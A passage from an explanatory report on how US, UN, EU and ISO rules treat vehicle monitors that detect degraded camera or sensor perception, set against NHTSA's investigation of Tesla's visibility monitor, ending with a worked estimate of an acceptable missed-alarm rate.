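Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer all 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. These include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, driver alerts and efforts to reduce false alarms. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material. The August deadline still applied to the other 16, including those about the monitor's error counts, its thresholds, the times to an alert and the reasons for removing the chime.

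Tesla had made a similar argument in a separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD. Electrek (2026) reports that in January the company called the volume of simultaneous requests "unduly burdensome" and still had 8,313 records to review by hand at about 300 a day, which would take about 28 days.

Both deadlines in the visibility case have passed. As of early December 2026, Tesla's answers do not appear to be public, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case or announced a recall. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, so this one would be finished by September 2027.

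Some recalls of Tesla's driving software have not required new parts. Fortune (2024) reports that Tesla planned to fix earlier FSD problems, including slowly rolling through stop signs, with online updates. An update could also restore the chime or change the monitor's threshold, but it could not add radar to a car built without it.

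## What do regulations and standards require of such monitors?

The US standard for automatic emergency braking requires a car to detect blocked sensors and warn the driver, but it doesn't require a warning about fog that the car hasn't detected. UN and EU rules for more automated vehicles deal with weather more directly. None of these US, UN or EU rules limits the share of degraded episodes that a monitor may miss.

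### Blocked sensors in the US standard

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) will require it on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year. Manufacturers may use any sensors, including cameras alone.

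*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires AEB to check itself continuously for malfunctions, including any loss of performance "caused solely by sensor obstructions". AEB must show the driver a telltale (a warning light or symbol) when it detects a malfunction or adjusts its own performance to below the required level.

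Mud that covers the camera clearly falls under this duty. A rainstorm is harder to classify because of the word "solely". Suppose drops on the windscreen shorten the detection distance from 60 m to 50 m, rain in the air shortens it to 40 m, and the car needs 45 m to stop. The drops alone would have left the car enough room to stop, so they aren't the sole cause of the failure.

NHTSA requires only that a driver wearing a seat belt can see the telltale, and leaves the rest of its design to manufacturers. The telltale need not make a sound, identify the cause of the problem or explain how to fix it. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, had asked for it to give instructions, such as to clean the sensor, but NHTSA replied that these could go in the owner's manual.

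The standard also has no equivalent of aviation's time to alert. Bosch, which supplies such systems, suggested requiring "an appreciable time interval" between self-checks. NHTSA rejected the wording because it isn't an objective measure, but didn't specify a number instead.

### Fog, darkness and low sun

NHTSA's 2023 proposal was broader than the final rule. It would have required a warning in any situation that kept automatic emergency braking (AEB) from meeting the standard, and NHTSA gave low visibility as an example of a malfunction likely to clear up by itself. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car manufacturers, objected that drivers would get too many warnings. Both the Alliance and the consumer group Consumer Reports wanted to limit the warning to hardware and software failures and exclude heavy fog and snow.

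Under NHTSA's final rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), whether a telltale is required depends on how the system responds to the conditions. In NHTSA's example, a telltale is required when snow covers the sensors and disables AEB, but not when snow only makes AEB work less well, as long as the system has "made no internal adjustments".

If two cars in the same fog are both unable to detect a pedestrian in time, only the car that detects the fog and limits its automatic braking must warn the driver. The other car doesn't detect the fog and changes nothing, so it complies without warning the driver of its loss of perception. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the duty to warn about fog by leaving out the fog monitor.

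NHTSA argues that a car often can't measure the external conditions that limit AEB, such as sand or gravel on the road, and that many of them are temporary. This is a good reason not to require a warning about gravel, but a weaker reason not to require one about fog, which a camera can detect from fading contrast, though not in every case.

Darkness is different because the brakes have to work in it. The table shows how the standard treats each condition.

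| Condition | Part of the braking tests? | When the car must warn the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Mud, ice or snow on the sensor | No | When the blockage alone brings AEB below the required level |
| Fog, rain or falling snow | No | Only when the system reduces its own performance below that level |
| Darkness | Yes, for pedestrians | Only when the system reduces its own performance below that level |
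| Low sun ahead or behind | No | Only when the system reduces its own performance below that level |

The dark tests take place at 0.2 lux or less, not counting light from the car's own headlamps, which testers set to low beam in some runs and high beam in others. A typical family room has at least 250 times as much light. Tests with a vehicle ahead are done only in daylight. According to eCFR, testers also don't drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 25 degrees of the car's direction, so the tests avoid the worst glare.

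Crash figures help explain these choices. NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, while 72% of fatal rear-end crashes happen in clear weather. Fog tests would also be hard to repeat. The agency fails a car that touches the dummy even once, so it would need the same fog every time.

Consumer test programmes also cover darkness. IIHS told NHTSA that, among 2023 models, 33 of the 194 pedestrian braking systems it had rated in daylight (17%) avoided the dummy in every test, as did 12 of the 114 it had rated at night (11%). These ratings, based partly on manufacturers' data, measure how often the brakes prevent a collision, not whether a car that hit the dummy had warned its driver that its sensing was impaired.

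### Who checks the warning

US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can then test them. The regulation, as published in the eCFR, requires clean sensors and an unlit telltale during the automatic emergency braking (AEB) tests. The tests can therefore show that AEB works in those conditions, but they can't show whether the monitor fails to warn of degraded sensors.

The Alliance and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to define "malfunction" and add a test for the telltale. The Alliance argued that without a definition, manufacturers could decide what counts as a malfunction and then reduce AEB's performance as far as they liked, or switch it off. NHTSA (2024) refused both requests in its November 2024 reply. It agreed with Toyota's reading that the manufacturer chooses what to monitor and what to treat as a malfunction, and wrote that systems don't have to detect every condition that reduces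 their performance.

The agency argued that any list of malfunctions would leave some out, and that the requirement is already objective because it refers to the braking performance that the standard defines. The second argument is sound in principle, because testers could cover part of a camera, see whether the car still stops for the dummy, and check the telltale. But the regulation doesn't include such a test, so a manufacturer's choice of threshold could go unexamined.

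NHTSA plans to describe its check of the telltale in a separate laboratory procedure. It says such checks typically create an obvious failure, for example by disconnecting the system's power. A monitor that recognised only a camera that had failed completely would pass such a check, but it could still miss a leaf on the lens, which cut a detector's mAP by more than half in the road test by Wan and colleagues.

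IIHS gave NHTSA two examples of less obvious faults that produced no warning: a radar knocked out of alignment in a crash and a camera left crooked after a windscreen replacement. Both sensors presumably still had power, so a test that cuts the power wouldn't have revealed the missing warnings.

### A deadline that may move

Most manufacturers must comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking standard from 1 September 2029, and small-volume manufacturers a year later. The November 2024 amendments did not change these dates or the duty to detect malfunctions. In January 2025, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the amendments' effective date.

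The Alliance also challenged the standard in court that month. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) from 2029 to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication to comment. One reason for the proposed delay is that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that AEB still has trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light.

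The same proposal would add procedures to verify that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. NHTSA's announcement doesn't describe the malfunctions that testers would create, and the test's value depends on them. Disconnecting a cable would show only that the warning light works, while covering the camera step by step would show whether the light comes on before the camera is too obscured for the car to brake for the dummy.

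Even a good test of this kind would cover only emergency braking. The investigation of Tesla's monitor concerns an alleged safety defect in a driver-assistance system, not a breach of FMVSS 127.

### UN and EU rules

Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, including EU members, approve each vehicle type before it is sold. An independent technical service tests the vehicle and examines the manufacturer's safety documents. Its assessors can therefore question a monitor's design even if no track test covers the monitor.

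UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. The manufacturer has to declare the system's boundaries, the limits of the conditions it is designed for, and the system has to inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one. The regulation allows for the possibility that a system may not recognise certain environmental conditions, in which case the only safeguard is the driver, who must keep watching the road. As in the US treatment of fog, the duty to warn begins only once the system has detected the problem.

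UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is stricter because it covers Level 3 systems, whose drivers may look away from the road. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and the technical service checks this distance on a track. The distance must be at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The system must also have a strategy to detect and compensate for weather that shortens this distance. It can slow the vehicle, hand over to the driver or prevent activation.

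The regulation also requires the system to keep confirming its own performance. One example is a check that the system has detected an object at the declared distance or further since the vehicle started. Unlike a link check, which tests only the hardware, this tests perception. But a detection made in clear air doesn't show that the system can detect objects in a fog bank the car enters ten minutes later, so a useful check has to be recent. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a car 46 m away keeps only 25% of its contrast, and whether that is enough for detection depends on the detector.

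If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before starting a manoeuvre to stop safely. At a constant 60 km/h, the car would travel 167 m in that time, more than three times the minimum detection distance. A car that has lost much of its view therefore has to slow down during the handover. Assessors judge the strategy for bad weather mainly from the manufacturer's documents, because the track tests take place in conditions the system can operate in.

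EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the automated driving system of a driverless vehicle to recognise when it is reaching the limits of its permitted operating conditions and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without relying on a driver. A warning light would not be enough, since there may be nobody on board who can drive. The regulation sets out an indicative safety target of one death per ten million hours of operation for the whole vehicle, but doesn't divide this risk among components such as the monitor.

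### ISO standards and a limit on missed alarms

ISO 21448 deals with fog more directly than FMVSS 127 because it covers systems that perform inadequately even when every part works as designed. Developers have to identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A run-time monitor that restricts the system in fog is one way to reduce the risk. The standard also calls for observing vehicles after sale, but manufacturers can only use those observations to improve later updates, not to warn a driver who is in fog now.

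ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to machine learning. It treats monitoring during operation as one way to compensate for a network's weaknesses, such as unreliable output on unfamiliar images. Under both documents, the developer chooses the monitor and must justify its error rates. Neither document is law, but an assessor or a court may ask whether a manufacturer followed them.

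A single limit may not suit all monitors. A car that can stop within 30 m needs less from its monitor than one on a motorway, and a car with radar may lose little when its camera fails. The limit could instead be derived from the risk each vehicle is allowed to pose. If the camera is degraded for a share π of driving time, the monitor misses a share m of that time, and each hour of undetected degradation causes h deaths on average, the expected number of deaths from this cause per hour of driving is π·m·h.

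Suppose the camera is degraded 2% of the time and h is 1 in 10,000. Even if nothing else on the vehicle ever caused a death, the monitor could miss at most 5% of degraded time without exceeding the EU's indicative target. If degraded episodes are equally long and the monitor either detects or misses each one entirely, showing this with 95% confidence would take 59 independent episodes without a miss. Under the current rules, a manufacturer can meet its duty to detect degradation without publishing m, and no regulator has set a maximum for m.
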